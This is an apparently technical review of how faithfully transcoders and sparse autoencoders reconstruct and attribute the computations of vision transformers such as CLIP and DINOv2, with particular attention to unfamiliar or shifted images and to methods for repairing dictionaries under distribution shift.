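| [CLS] | Last one | −0.04 | 5.4% | 0.010 |
| Patch tokens | All 12 | −11.1 | 35.2% | 0.412 |
| Patch tokens | Last five | +0.05 | 15.0% | 0.079 |
| Patch tokens | Last two | −0.13 | 2.5% | 0.002 |

Replacing the [CLS] token in all 12 blocks does not lower accuracy, but it changes about one answer in ten. On the 10,000 images of the CIFAR-100 test set, that would be about 1,040 changed labels, with a net gain of seven correct ones. Replacing the patch tokens in the last five blocks changes even more answers, 15 per cent, while accuracy rises by 0.05 points.

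Chatzoudis and colleagues conclude that the replacement model closely matches CLIP when it replaces only [CLS] or only late layers. For patch tokens, that conclusion seems fair when the last two blocks are replaced but is hard to agree with when the last five are.

Some of the flips are probably harmless. CLIP gets 38 per cent of these images wrong, and when its top two labels score almost equally, a tiny error can swap them. Counting flips separately for images on which CLIP was confident would show how many are serious.

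Replacing only the last block, and only for the [CLS] token, still changes 5.4 per cent of the answers. This is one of the blocks with an R-squared of at least 0.96, but that figure averages over all tokens and may not hold for [CLS]. Chatzoudis and colleagues tested their attributions on this same block.

### Testing the layer shares

For patch tokens, Chatzoudis and colleagues found that a layer's own features account for most of its MLP output, and features from nearby layers account for a little. For [CLS], the shares are spread widely across layers, and several early layers have shares as large as the last layer's own. They conclude that [CLS] gathers information from many layers.

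At least part of the early credit may have a simpler explanation. The [CLS] token starts as the same vector for every image and gradually picks up information about the image. Joseph and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on [CLS] tokens alone and found that fewer than 5 per cent of the features were ever active in the first four layers, compared with nearly all in the last two. This fits the idea that early [CLS] tokens vary little between images.

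As Chatzoudis and colleagues write them, the cross-layer transcoders have no constant term, so features must supply the average part of each MLP output. Early [CLS] features that fire the same way on every image could do this, and their shares would then be large without carrying any information about the image. Subtracting each term's average, as described earlier, would show whether this is happening.

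Chatzoudis and colleagues tested the shares on the reconstruction of the last MLP output in ViT-B/32. For each image, they ranked the 12 source layers by share, then gave CLIP a reconstruction without the top-ranked layer's contribution, or one with only the contributions of the top four. If the layers with the largest shares matter most, removing the top one should clearly harm CLIP's performance, and keeping only the top four should harm it little. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with the KL divergence from CLIP's own answers in brackets.

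| Images | Full reconstruction | Top layer removed | Only top four kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 61.31 (0.010) | 59.68 (0.080) | 59.96 (0.071) |
| COCO | 43.26 (0.010) | 42.98 (0.162) | 43.02 (0.016) |
| ImageNet-100 | 80.54 (0.007) | 74.94 (0.232) | 80.56 (0.011) |

ImageNet-100 fits the prediction well. CIFAR-100 doesn't, because keeping only the top four layers does nearly as much damage as removing the top one, so the eight layers with the lowest shares evidently matter there. COCO supports the shares, but the evidence is in the KL divergence, since accuracy barely changes in either case. Removing the top layer gives a KL divergence twice as high as on CIFAR-100, and keeping only the top four gives one almost as low as the full reconstruction does.

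On their project page, Chatzoudis and colleagues call the top-ranked layers "necessary and sufficient". The ImageNet-100 and COCO results are consistent with that, but the CIFAR-100 result is not.

The layer with the largest [CLS] share is not always the one that matters most to the label, which casts some doubt on the ranking. Chatzoudis and colleagues ran the test on all tokens, as in the table, and again on [CLS] alone. Changes to the patch tokens at the last block can't affect the label, and the full reconstruction gives identical results in both versions, as expected. Removing the top layer gives different results, so the two versions must have chosen different layers for some images. A ranking based on [CLS] alone would be expected to find the more damaging layer, and on ImageNet-100 it did (KL divergence of 0.273 against 0.232). But on CIFAR-100 (0.070 against 0.080) and COCO (0.116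 against 0.162), removing the layer chosen from all tokens did more damage.

A more basic problem is that Chatzoudis and colleagues did not remove a random layer or the lowest-ranked one as a control. Removing a layer with a share of 0.5 changes the vector far more than removing one with a share of 0.05. A change that large would be expected to do some damage even if the layer weren't specially important to CLIP. Without a control, it's unclear how much of the 5.6-point drop on ImageNet-100 is due to the layer's importance.

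The test is also narrow. It covers only the last MLP block, although the paper reports shares for all 12. The transcoders leave out attention, so a layer whose attention moved crucial information to [CLS] gets no credit for doing so. All the images came from the transcoder's own collection, and zero-shot classification was the only task. Testing each transcoder on the other two collections would have been cheap, since the same network already had transcoders trained on all three. (For a different task, the nearest equivalent is the comparison of generated images in *DifFRACT*, where the replacement model kept the overall composition but changed fine details.)

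In the supplement, Chatzoudis and colleagues also took one photograph and looked up the three training images with the most similar feature activations at each layer. At the early layers, these images had similar colours and layout to the photograph, while at the deepest layers they showed the same activity, surfing. The examples help people see what the features respond to, but they don't test retrieval because the supplement doesn't compare them with the images that CLIP itself would have ranked as most similar.

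### A random control, using icons

*Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* studies how CLIP and DINOv2 recognise abstract concepts in icons, such as "angry" in a picture of a face and fire, and it includes a random control. Its per-layer transcoders were trained on ImageNet photographs, so the icons are a change of style, though probably an easy one because they have plain backgrounds. On the icons, the transcoders explained 92 per cent of the variance in CLIP and 98 per cent in DINOv2. The paper gives no matching figures for photographs, so one can't tell how much the change of style reduced the variance explained.

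With all 12 blocks replaced, the flip rate of 9.8 per cent is much lower than the 35.2 per cent that Chatzoudis and colleagues found for patch tokens on CIFAR-100. The comparison is rough because the CLIP weights, images and labels all differ. The icon study also allowed 1,024 active features per token, against 128 in the CIFAR-100 study. An MLP output in this network has only 768 dimensions, fewer than the number of features the transcoder uses to build it. This makes a close fit easier to achieve, and many different combinations of features could produce the same output.

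For the control, the researchers added random noise to the features that carried the most MassFlow, the paper's measure of credit, and then to an equal number of randomly chosen features outside the circuit. At the strongest noise level, disturbing the circuit raised the negative log-probability of the correct label by 1.45 to 3.40, depending on how much of the circuit they disturbed. (An increase of 3.40 means the probability fell by a factor of about 30.) Disturbing the random features raised it by less than 0.006.

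This is much better evidence than a removal test without a control. But the random features matched the circuit only in number. About 95 per cent of all features are inactive on any given image, so a random draw will contain mostly inactive ones. The tiny effect suggests that disturbing these does almost nothing, which would make the control easy to beat. Random features as active as those in the circuit would have made a harder test.

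The researchers also found that the circuit is not enough by itself. When they ablated every other feature, CLIP's score for the correct concept was about as low as when they ablated everything. Restoring the most active 3 per cent of the features outside the circuit brought the score back to 50 per cent of its original value, and restoring 4 per cent brought it to 98 per cent. When they replaced the circuit with a random one of the same size, the score stayed low even after they had restored all the outside features, which is good evidence that the real circuit is necessary.

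The extra 4 per cent may not be the small addition the paper describes. Only about 5 per cent of features are active on a typical image, so if the 4 per cent is a share of all outside features, it includes most of the active ones.

### Transcoders in vision-language models

Two 2026 studies applied transcoders to Gemma 3 4B, which takes images and text and produces text. Both placed the transcoders in its language model, which receives each image as 256 vectors from a separate vision encoder. Neither study tested transcoders inside the vision encoder, so their results are about what a language model does with visual information.

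In *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*, Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) trained per-layer transcoders on plain text, captioned ImageNet images and questions about images. Adding images to the training data lowered the reconstruction error at every layer compared with text alone. They measured this error on the same kind of data they trained on, and they note that the error doesn't directly show how well the transcoders explain anything else.

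To test a circuit, Yang and colleagues gave the model a picture of Mars and the words "This is the planet". When they suppressed the features for Mars and switched on features for Earth, the output changed to Earth. This shows that the features control the replacement model's answer, but the interventions were not run on the original Gemma, so it may reach its answer differently. The evaluation is also qualitative. People had to assemble each circuit by hand, which Yang and colleagues say makes quantitative testing difficult.

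*Transcoders Trace Visual Grounding and Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models* comes closer to testing attributions. Its transcoders were trained partly on COCO and left about 5 per cent of the variance unexplained. The test images were new but of a familiar kind, since they came from Flickr30K, another collection of captioned everyday photographs. For a word in a caption, the researchers ranked the image patches by attribution, removed the top one, five or ten, and measured how far the word's probability fell. In the examples they show, removing patches chosen with transcoders generally had a larger effect than removing those chosen with sparse autoencoders. These are individual examples, not averages over a test set, and the researchers acknowledge that their samples are small. They also report no comparison with randomly chosen patches.

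It does have a different control, which uses questions unrelated to the image. When the model was asked for the capital of France, removing the ten top-ranked patches made almost no difference. This is weak evidence for the ranking, since removing any ten patches would presumably have left the answer unchanged. The graphs for these questions are more informative. They had very few links from the image to the answer, as a faithful attribution should.

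The same study tested whether the graphs could be used to predict which answers were hallucinations. A simple classifier using five properties of each graph, such as how far apart the linked tokens were, reached an AUC of 0.68 on 150 answers. (AUC is the chance that the classifier ranks a random hallucination above a random correct answer, so guessing gives 0.5.) The graphs therefore seem to carry some information about the model's behavior, but a weak signal across whole graphs can't confirm that any particular link is right.

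## Measuring the transcoder on unfamiliar images

The clearest early evidence that a simplified model can match the original on familiar inputs but not on others comes from language models and tools simpler than transcoders. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2024), Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues trained small transformers to predict the right closing bracket in strings of nested brackets, such as "([]){}". They then used 1,000 training strings to choose a few directions in the vectors that determine which tokens attend to which, and simplified the models' attention by keeping only those directions.

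The simplified model gave nearly the same answers as the original on familiar bracket patterns, even with as few as four directions. Their answers differed considerably on new patterns, which the original still handled almost perfectly. Another simplification, which forced all attention onto a single token, matched the original on every test except strings nested more deeply than those in training. The original got about 75 per cent of these right and the simplified version got slightly more, which also counts as unfaithful by the standard used here.

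Friedman and colleagues found a similar gap in models trained to complete Java code. The gap was largest for an attention head that helps to repeat names from earlier in the code. With this head simplified, the model matched the original on 75 per cent of such predictions in Java, but on as few as 61 per cent in other programming languages. Deeper nesting within Java made no noticeable difference, so results from one kind of shift can't be assumed to hold for others.

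These experiments simplified attention, which transcoders do not change. *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift* (2026) tested transcoders in language models and also found that the kind of shift matters. In GPT-2 Small, the change in prediction loss was 0.020 on text from a new domain, 0.028 on web text from a different period and 0.047 on adversarial examples.

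### Choosing the images

A good test uses several known kinds of shift, at known strengths where possible. Standard datasets cover most of the kinds described earlier. ImageNet-C applies 15 types of corruption, such as noise and blur, to ordinary ImageNet photographs at five levels of severity. *NEO* (2025), a study of how to adapt vision transformers to new data, also uses ImageNet-Sketch, which has 50 sketches for each of 1,000 classes, and ImageNet-R, which has 30,000 artistic renditions of 200 classes.

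Each collection needs a suitable set of familiar images for comparison.

| Kind of shift | Possible test images | Familiar images for comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Corruption | ImageNet-C | The same photographs, uncorrupted |
| Change of style | ImageNet-Sketch, ImageNet-R | Photographs of the same classes |
| New classes | iNaturalist (plants and animals) | Photographs of the training classes at the same resolution |
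| New field | Satellite or medical images | As above |
| Fine-tuned backbone | The transcoder's usual images | The same images in the network before fine-tuning |

Corrupted images make the cleanest test because each can be compared with its original. If the transcoder does worse on the blurred version of a photograph, the difference can't be due to the photograph's subject.

Researchers should also choose the transcoder's settings without looking at the shifted images, because images used to choose the settings are no longer unfamiliar. *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* did this well by choosing its settings on ImageNet photographs before testing on icons.

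### Running the comparison

The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the original model on the familiar and the shifted images. For every layer and token, store the input and output of the MLP block. Store the final embedding and the model's answer too.
2. Give each transcoder the stored inputs, and compare its predictions with the stored outputs. This measures each transcoder's own error before any errors compound.
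3. Run the replacement model on the same images with transcoders for the [CLS] token, for the patch tokens and for all tokens. Compare its embeddings and answers with the stored ones.
4. Subtract the familiar-image results from the shifted-image results.

These measurements don't require correct labels, because they compare the transcoder with the original model. A hospital could test a transcoder on its own scans without paying anyone to annotate them.

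Comparing steps 2 and 3 helps explain a failure. If the replacement model's answers get worse while each transcoder's error stays the same, the rest of the network has probably become more sensitive to errors of that size. If the transcoders' errors also grow, the transcoders have become less accurate.

The results should be separated by layer because different shifts appear at different depths. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders at several layers of an image classifier to detect unfamiliar images. Close-ups of textures and corrupted photographs were easiest to detect at earlier layers. Artistic renditions were easiest to detect at the last layer, where corrupted photographs largely overlapped with clean ones. This suggests that a test of the last layer alone could miss a problem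 with blurred images, although the study measured changes in activations rather than transcoder failures.

A good reconstruction score on early [CLS] tokens is poor evidence of robustness, because these tokens hardly vary between images and a transcoder can reconstruct them well under any shift. In *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025) found that early [CLS] tokens in DINOv2 carried no information.

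Averages over patch tokens can also mislead. Most of a pencil sketch is blank paper, which is probably easy to reconstruct, so a transcoder could fail on every patch containing a line and still have a low average error. Reporting the error separately for patches that contain lines, or for the tenth of patches with the highest error, would reveal this.

### Subtracting the familiar-image error

Step 4 matters because transcoders already make errors on familiar images. In the earlier CIFAR-100 test, replacing the MLP outputs for all patch tokens changed 35.2 per cent of CLIP's answers. If the same transcoder changed 40 per cent of answers on sketches, the shift to sketches would account for only about five percentage points.

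The subtraction is fair only if the two measurements are comparable, and there are three common ways for them not to be.

- **The list of possible answers.** Choosing among 1,000 classes gives more chances for a flip than choosing among 200. ImageNet-R has 200 classes, so its familiar comparison should use the same 200.
- **The model's confidence.** Blur may bring CLIP's top two scores closer together, which makes flips more likely. Comparing images with similar gaps between the top two scores removes much of this effect.
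- **The variance in R-squared.** Suppose the average squared error is 1 on both familiar photographs and pictures of aircraft, but the activations have a variance of 10 on the photographs and only 2 on the aircraft, which resemble each other. R-squared falls from 0.9 to 0.5 although the transcoder is no less accurate. Dividing both errors by the familiar-image variance avoids this.

There is another possible explanation for a large excess error: the new images may be harder for *any* transcoder to reconstruct. To find out, researchers can train a second transcoder of the same design on the shifted images. If T is the original transcoder and T′ the new one, there are two differences to report:

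excess over familiar images = error of T on shifted images − error of T on familiar images

cost of unfamiliarity = error of T on shifted images − error of T′ on shifted images.

For example, suppose T has a relative squared error of 0.10 on photographs and 0.25 on satellite images, while T′, which was trained on satellite images, has an error of 0.22 on them. The excess is 0.15, but unfamiliarity accounts for only 0.03 of it. The other 0.12 remains even with T′.

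Chatzoudis and colleagues could make this comparison by testing each of their transcoders on the other two collections as well as its own. That would give nine results. Each collection would have one result from the transcoder trained on it and two from transcoders trained on the others.

The icon study appears to be the only 2026 test of transcoders inside a vision encoder on images that clearly differ from the transcoders' training set. When transcoders replaced all 12 MLP blocks, the average cosine similarity between the final embeddings and the originals was 0.923 for CLIP and 0.968 for DINOv2. These values are hard to interpret because embeddings of two unrelated icons may also be fairly similar. Without matching results for photographs, it is also unknown how much more error the transcoders introduce on icons than on familiar images.

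### When the original model is wrong

Unfamiliar images tend to cause more mistakes, so it becomes more important to keep accuracy and agreement apart. There are four possible cases.

| | Replacement model gives the same answer | Replacement model gives a different answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original model is right | The outputs agree | A failure that lowers accuracy |
| Original model is wrong | The outputs agree, as they should | A failure, even if the new answer is correct |

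An ordinary classifier can be wrong on every image from new classes because the correct answer isn't among its labels. Agreement is still a useful measure in that case, even though accuracy is not.

The icon study's totals (accuracy of 74.3 per cent for CLIP and 72.9 per cent for the replacement model, with a flip rate of 9.8 per cent) allow a rough version of this table. Let b be the percentage of all icons that went from right to wrong, c the percentage that went from wrong to right, and d the percentage that went from one wrong answer to another. Then

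b − c = 1.4, and b + c + d = 9.8.

None of these can be negative, so b must lie between 1.4 and 5.6. The replacement model therefore changed between 2 and 8 per cent of CLIP's correct answers, and between 16 and 33 per cent of its wrong ones. It was at least twice as likely to change an answer when CLIP was wrong as when CLIP was right.

This may be mostly because CLIP is less confident when it is wrong. But it's an awkward result for anyone who wants to use attributions to explain mistakes, because the replacement model is least reliable in those cases.

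### When the attribution changes

A changed layer share isn't necessarily a failure, because the model may compute differently on unfamiliar images. For example, CLIP might recognise a photographed cat partly by its fur texture, which a sketch lacks, so an attribution that stayed the same for the sketch would be wrong.

The icon study has a likely example. Some of its icons contain the written name of the concept, such as the word "NEWS". On icons that were mostly text, CLIP's circuits often ran from features for simple visual properties to features for text, a route distinctive to these images. The transcoders and their training images were the same for every icon, so the difference may have come from CLIP reading the word.

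The results for DINOv2 support this explanation. DINOv2 learned without captions, so it should be less likely to connect written words with concepts, and its circuits showed a much weaker shift towards text features. The evidence is somewhat limited because the naming method could give a feature a text label only if the icon contained text. But that rule applied to both networks, so it doesn't easily explain the difference.

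Graded corruptions offer a more systematic check. Take a photograph, blur it in five steps, and record the transcoder's error and the layer shares at each step. If the shares change while the error is still close to its familiar level, the change probably comes from the model. If they change only once the error has grown, they may reflect the transcoder's failure instead. A second transcoder, trained on blurred images, would help here too. If it gives the same new shares with a low error, that is further evidence that the model itself has changed. (Both transcoders could still have learned the same wrong shortcut, which this test wouldn't detect.)

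### How reconstruction error varies between collections

The broadest results on unfamiliar images come from a sparse autoencoder, not a transcoder. In *Beyond Interpretability* (2025), Chatzoudis, Li and colleagues trained a single autoencoder on CLIP's final [CLS] tokens for images from CIFAR-100, Tiny-ImageNet and CUB-200, a dataset of bird photographs. They then applied it to six other datasets.

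They wanted to use its features to improve CLIP's answers. Their method strengthens the features that are active on an image and moves the [CLS] vector x accordingly. Before a final rescaling, the new vector is

x + α(x − b) + αε,

where b is close to the average [CLS] vector, ε is the autoencoder's reconstruction error and α sets the strength. The middle term exaggerates whatever is distinctive about the image, which often helps. The last term adds the autoencoder's error to CLIP's vector, so the method should do harm when reconstruction is poor.

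They set a limit on reconstruction error that 99 per cent of the CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet training images met, so that they could detect poor reconstruction without labels. The table gives the percentage of test images that met this limit. It also gives CLIP's accuracy in per cent without the method, with the shared autoencoder applied to every image, and with a separate autoencoder trained on each collection.

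| Collection | Images within the error limit | CLIP alone | Shared autoencoder | Collection's own autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 100% | 61.07 | 64.63 | 64.52 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 98.63% | 56.64 | 59.73 | 58.14 |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 85.52% | 31.61 | 30.76 | 34.65 |
| Caltech101 (objects) | 23.82% | 78.53 | 79.72 | 80.95 |
| Flower102 | 22.72% | 63.70 | 64.11 | 64.81 |
| SUN (scenes) | 6.97% | 51.79 | 45.78 | 54.80 |
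| Food101 | 0.89% | 80.72 | 81.06 | 81.20 |
| CUB-200 (birds) | 0.62% | 51.76 | 48.81 | 52.69 |
| Aircraft | 0.09% | 24.87 | 18.57 | 27.69 |

The last column shows why it is useful to compare against a second dictionary, trained on the kind of images being tested. On Aircraft, the shared autoencoder lowered accuracy by 6.3 points, while one trained on aircraft raised it by 2.8. The method can therefore work on aircraft, and the problem was the shared autoencoder's dictionary.

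Surprisingly, most satellite images met the limit and almost no aircraft photographs did, even though satellite images look very unlike everyday photographs. Resolution may explain this. Images in CIFAR-100, Tiny-ImageNet and EuroSAT are only 32 or 64 pixels square and have to be enlarged for CLIP, while the other collections have much sharper images. The autoencoder may have learned to reconstruct blurry images of almost anything. Nobody seems to have tested this, but an easy test would be to shrink the aircraft photographs to 64 pixels before giving them to CLIP.

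The shared autoencoder reconstructed the birds poorly even though they were in its training set. Its squared error on them was about 1.9 times the variance, which is worse than always predicting the average. Autoencoders trained on a single collection had an error of about 0.3 times the variance or less. CUB-200, the bird collection, has only about 6,000 training images, against 150,000 in the other two collections combined, so sharp photographs of birds had little influence on the shared autoencoder's training. A transcoder may therefore fail to reconstruct a kind of image that was in its training set.

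Reconstruction error was a useful but unreliable warning that accuracy would fall. The three collections with the largest drops in accuracy, Aircraft, SUN and CUB-200, all had few images within the error limit. But Food101 also had very few, and its accuracy rose slightly. On EuroSAT, most images met the limit and accuracy still fell. A stricter limit, which only 54.20 per cent of EuroSAT images met, gave an even lower accuracy of 30.39 per cent. As with R-squared on familiar images, the size of an error doesn't show whether it affects the answer.

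The same study also shows that the error can be large without any shift. Chatzoudis, Li and colleagues trained the autoencoder on Tiny-ImageNet, but when they replaced CLIP's final [CLS] vector with its reconstruction on that same collection, accuracy still fell from 56.64 to 36.33 per cent. Someone who measured such a drop only on a new collection could easily blame the shift.

### Which features an unfamiliar image activates

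An attribution graph for an unfamiliar image can look ordinary. In *Sparsity as a Key*, Oh, Shin and Kim (2026) trained a sparse autoencoder on the [CLS] tokens of an ImageNet classifier and identified the most active features for each class. Images from iNaturalist that the classifier had labelled "plant pot" activated the plant-pot features, though more weakly than real plant pots did, and hardly activated the features for rosehips, a different class. The activation was also less concentrated in the few strongest features.

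This is desirable, because the features reflect the classifier's mistaken answer. It is also hard to avoid, since the autoencoder takes as input the same vector that the classifier uses to choose its label. But a researcher who looks only at the features' names, and not at their strength, would see a sensible explanation for "plant pot" and might miss the sign that the image was unfamiliar.

Karmacharya and colleagues used a similar idea to build a detector that compares an image's features with the average features for the class the model predicted. On a vision transformer, the detector's AUC averaged 0.924 across eight image collections with new classes. It was 0.981 for medical images from a COVID-19 repository and 0.986 for handwritten digits, but only 0.726 for SSB-Hard, a collection that closely resembles ImageNet. Such a detector could flag the more obvious cases in which attributions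 need checking, but it would miss many of the subtle ones. It also doesn't measure whether the features reconstruct the image's activations.

The same researchers used a vision-language model to judge whether the names of the active features fitted each image. They tested 200 familiar images, 200 with new classes or content, and 200 with corruptions or changes of style. The names fitted the familiar images better, and the gap was larger in later layers. The researchers caution that a mismatch in a later layer may come from an earlier error.

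If the classifier mistakes an unfamiliar animal for a dog, its dog features should be active, and the judge will mark them as a poor fit. That rating doesn't mean the transcoder has become less faithful.

### Useful features and faithful attributions

Olson and colleagues tested whether sparse features help a classifier handle unfamiliar images. They took [CLS] embeddings from DINOv2 and CLIP, and the equivalent from ResNet, an older, non-transformer network. For each network, they used labelled ImageNet photographs to train one simple classifier on the embeddings and another on a sparse autoencoder's features. The table gives accuracy in per cent, first with the embeddings and then with the features.

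| Images | DINOv2 | CLIP | ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (familiar) | 83.23 → 83.84 | 79.67 → 81.85 | 80.14 → 78.28 |
| ImageNet-V2 (new photographs) | 75.00 → 75.46 | 70.16 → 72.54 | 68.61 → 66.38 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 62.18 → 63.38 | 53.50 → 53.83 | 28.75 → 25.37 |
| ImageNet-A (difficult photographs) | 58.19 → 61.83 | 42.07 → 39.56 | 5.00 → 2.61 |
| ImageNet-R (artistic renditions) | 75.15 → 66.31 | 57.54 → 55.77 | 27.34 → 23.21 |

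The results only partly support Olson and colleagues' conclusion that the features improve performance on unfamiliar images. Accuracy rose in five of the 12 comparisons on shifted images and fell in seven. DINOv2 improved on three of the four shifted collections, but it also had the largest change, a loss of 8.84 points on artistic renditions.

Even a clear improvement wouldn't show that attributions are faithful, because the experiment trains a new classifier, which can use the features in any way that predicts the labels. The classifier also has eight times as many inputs as the original embedding has dimensions. Olson and colleagues speculate that training the autoencoder on ImageNet makes the classes easier to fit, which would raise accuracy without making the features describe DINOv2 any better.

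Features can be more useful because they are less faithful. Suppose a model relies on grass to recognise cows, and an autoencoder fails to capture the grass. A classifier trained on the autoencoder's features has to use the cow's shape instead, and will probably do better on cows at the beach. But an attribution based on the same features would leave out the grass, which was the main reason for the model's answer. Conversely, a new classifier may fail on paintings because it learned from photographs how to weigh the features, even if the features describe the model's activations on paintings well.

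PatchSAE, another sparse autoencoder for CLIP, raises the same problem. Chatzoudis, Li and colleagues describe it as improving accuracy by masking features according to class. Accuracy can only rise if some of CLIP's answers change, so the features left after masking can't fully explain CLIP's original answers.

A fairer test of the same autoencoders would take little extra work. Researchers could convert the features back into a [CLS] embedding and give it to the classifier they had already trained on the original embeddings, instead of training a new classifier on the features. They could then report how often replacing the original embedding with the converted one changed the classifier's answer on paintings compared with photographs, whether or not either answer was correct.

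## Why a dictionary loses accuracy under shift, and what repairs it

A transcoder's encoder determines which features are active, and its dictionary sets what each active feature adds to the output. Two 2026 papers attribute failures on unfamiliar inputs mainly to the dictionary but disagree about when it goes wrong. Lim, Kim and colleagues argue in *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift* that the dictionary fits familiar inputs but stops fitting when the model's activity moves to other directions. Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues argue in *Stop Probing, Start Coding* that many of the dictionary's directions were wrong from the start, and that new combinations of familiar concepts expose this. The evidence for both explanations comes from language models and artificial data, not vision models.

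### Directions that move

MLP outputs are usually concentrated in a few directions. To find these directions, Lim and colleagues use the second-moment matrix,

M = the average of yyᵀ over many inputs,

where y is the true MLP output. For any direction u of length one, uᵀMu is the average squared length of the outputs along u, or the energy in that direction. The eigenvectors of M are directions at right angles to each other, and the eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂ and so on give the energy in each, from highest to lowest. The active subspace is the space spanned by the top r eigenvectors.

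Write M′ for the same matrix on shifted inputs. Let P and P′ be the projections onto the active subspaces for familiar and shifted inputs, and let Q be the projection onto the r directions in which the dictionary's columns are concentrated. The "faithfulness gap" is

Δ = ‖P′ − Q‖,

the square root of the summed squared entries of P′ − Q. It is zero when the dictionary's main directions span the new active subspace, and √(2r) when they are all at right angles to it.

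In the simplest case, the outputs on photographs all lie along one direction, which the dictionary has learned. If the outputs on sketches lie along a direction 60 degrees away, the learned direction captures cos² 60° = 25 per cent of their energy and loses the other 75 per cent. The gap is √(2 sin² 60°) = 1.22, out of a maximum of 1.41.

Lim and colleagues prove two bounds. The first limits how far the active subspace can move:

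‖P′ − P‖ ≤ (2/γ) ‖M′ − M‖,

where γ = λᵣ − λᵣ₊₁ is the drop in energy between the last direction inside the active subspace and the first one outside it. A large rotation therefore requires a large change in M, unless this drop is small. The reverse doesn't hold. If blur halved every output, M would change a great deal but the active directions would stay where they were.

The other bound connects the gap to lost energy. Project the shifted outputs onto the dictionary's r main directions, measure the average squared length lost, and subtract the loss from the best possible r directions. This excess loss satisfies

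(γ′/2) Δ² ≤ excess loss ≤ ((λ′max − λ′min)/2) Δ²,

where γ′, λ′max and λ′min are the corresponding drop, largest eigenvalue and smallest eigenvalue for M′. In the 60-degree example, with a total energy of 1, both sides equal 1.5/2 = 0.75, which is exactly the energy lost.

These results are about projections, but a transcoder does not project. The GPT-2 dictionary in the experiments has 24,576 columns in 768 dimensions, so its columns probably span every direction, including those outside its top r. Whether it reconstructs a sketch depends on both which features fire and where the columns are concentrated. Lim and colleagues use projection loss as a proxy for faithfulness, and their bound on the change in the model's loss needs an extra term for the difference between the projection and the actual reconstruction.

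In a small artificial network, the gap and the reconstruction error rose together as the researchers gradually rotated and stretched the inputs. For a GPT-2 transcoder, the dataset with the larger gap had the smaller error. With r = 64 and a maximum gap of 11.3, the gap was 6.17 on newer web text and 9.79 on financial filings, but in the loss figures given earlier, the transcoder disturbed the model more on the web text.

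### Rotating and refitting the dictionary

The repair that Lim and colleagues propose, the Geometry-Adaptive Explainer, has four steps:

1. Run the original model on about 2,000 unlabelled shifted inputs, and compute M′ and its top r eigenvectors.
2. Rotate the dictionary. Keep only the part of each column that lies in the dictionary's r main directions, and map those directions onto the new active subspace. Many rotations would do this, so choose the one that moves the columns least overall.
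3. Refit the dictionary by regression, so that the existing feature activations reproduce the shifted outputs as closely as possible. One penalty discourages columns from leaving the new active subspace, and another discourages them from moving far from the rotated dictionary.
4. Keep the encoder. The same features fire on the same inputs, at the same strengths as before.

The regression has an exact solution, so the repair needs no gradient training. Excluding the search for good settings, the repair took 0.5 seconds for GPT-2 and 2.9 seconds for Pythia-1.4B, another open language model.

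Lim and colleagues measured the results in two main ways. One is the size of the change in the model's loss when the transcoder's prediction replaces the true output. The other is a causal score, normalised comprehensiveness, which measures how much the top 32 features matter. If s is the model's raw score for the target word, it is

(s with all features − s without the top 32) / |s with all features − s with none|.

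If the three values of s are 10, 6 and 5, the causal score is 4/5 = 0.8. It can exceed 1 when the features outside the top 32 work against the target word.

The table gives the gap before the repair and the causal score before and after it. The adversarial text consists of prompts meant to induce hallucinations.

| Model and text | Gap before | Causal score before | Causal score after |
|---|---|---|---|
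| GPT-2, familiar | 5.89 | 1.011 | 1.109 |
| GPT-2, newer web text | 6.17 | 1.017 | 1.494 |
| GPT-2, financial filings | 9.79 | 1.025 | 1.618 |
| GPT-2, adversarial | 9.97 | 0.737 | 0.963 |
| Pythia, familiar | 7.73 | 0.746 | 0.820 |
| Pythia, newer web text | 8.72 | 1.091 | 1.354 |
| Pythia, financial filings | 10.75 | 0.828 | 1.652 |
| Pythia, adversarial | 10.46 | 1.021 | 1.693 |

The repair raised the causal score every time. It also reduced the change in loss on all six shifted sets. The reduction was large for GPT-2 (from 0.0473 to 0.0014 on adversarial text) and smaller for Pythia (from 0.0354 to 0.0276).

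It is less clear that the shift caused the damage. On familiar text, the gap was already more than half its maximum. Before any repair, the causal score was higher on shifted text than on familiar text in five of the six cases, all except GPT-2 on adversarial text. The repair also helped on familiar text, so part of its benefit is unrelated to unfamiliar inputs. Lim and colleagues attribute that part to small differences between any sample of text and the full training set.

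The causal score has a more basic limitation, because it compares the transcoder's reconstruction only with reduced versions of itself, not with the original model's output. A high score shows that a few features produce most of the reconstruction's effect, which could be true even if the original model worked differently. It's also hard to see why a score of 1.6 would indicate a more faithful reconstruction than a score of 1.0. The change in loss does involve the original model, but because it's an average, it can hide changed answers, as accuracy can.

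### Alignment is not faithfulness

The most informative experiment applied the rotation and the refit separately, using the GPT-2 transcoder on adversarial text.

| Repair | Gap | Causal score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.63 | 0.74 |
| Rotation only | 0 | 0.44 |
| Refit only | 5.88 | 0.85 |
| Rotation, then refit | 1.59 | 0.96 |

Rotation alone closed the gap completely, but the causal score fell from 0.74 to 0.44, so the gap does not measure faithfulness.

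For example, swapping two columns of a perfect dictionary leaves the gap at zero because the columns still span the same space, but each of the two features now writes the other's output. The rotation repositions the columns without using information about when each feature fires, which only the refit uses. The refit alone left most of the gap open but reduced the change in loss from 0.0473 to 0.0058, about 90 per cent of the full method's improvement.

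The score may also be low partly because the rotation kept only 32 of 768 directions for this text. When the researchers kept 512 directions and used rotation alone for sparse autoencoders on GPT-2, the causal score rose on all three kinds of shifted text. Closing the gap can therefore help or harm, depending on what else changes.

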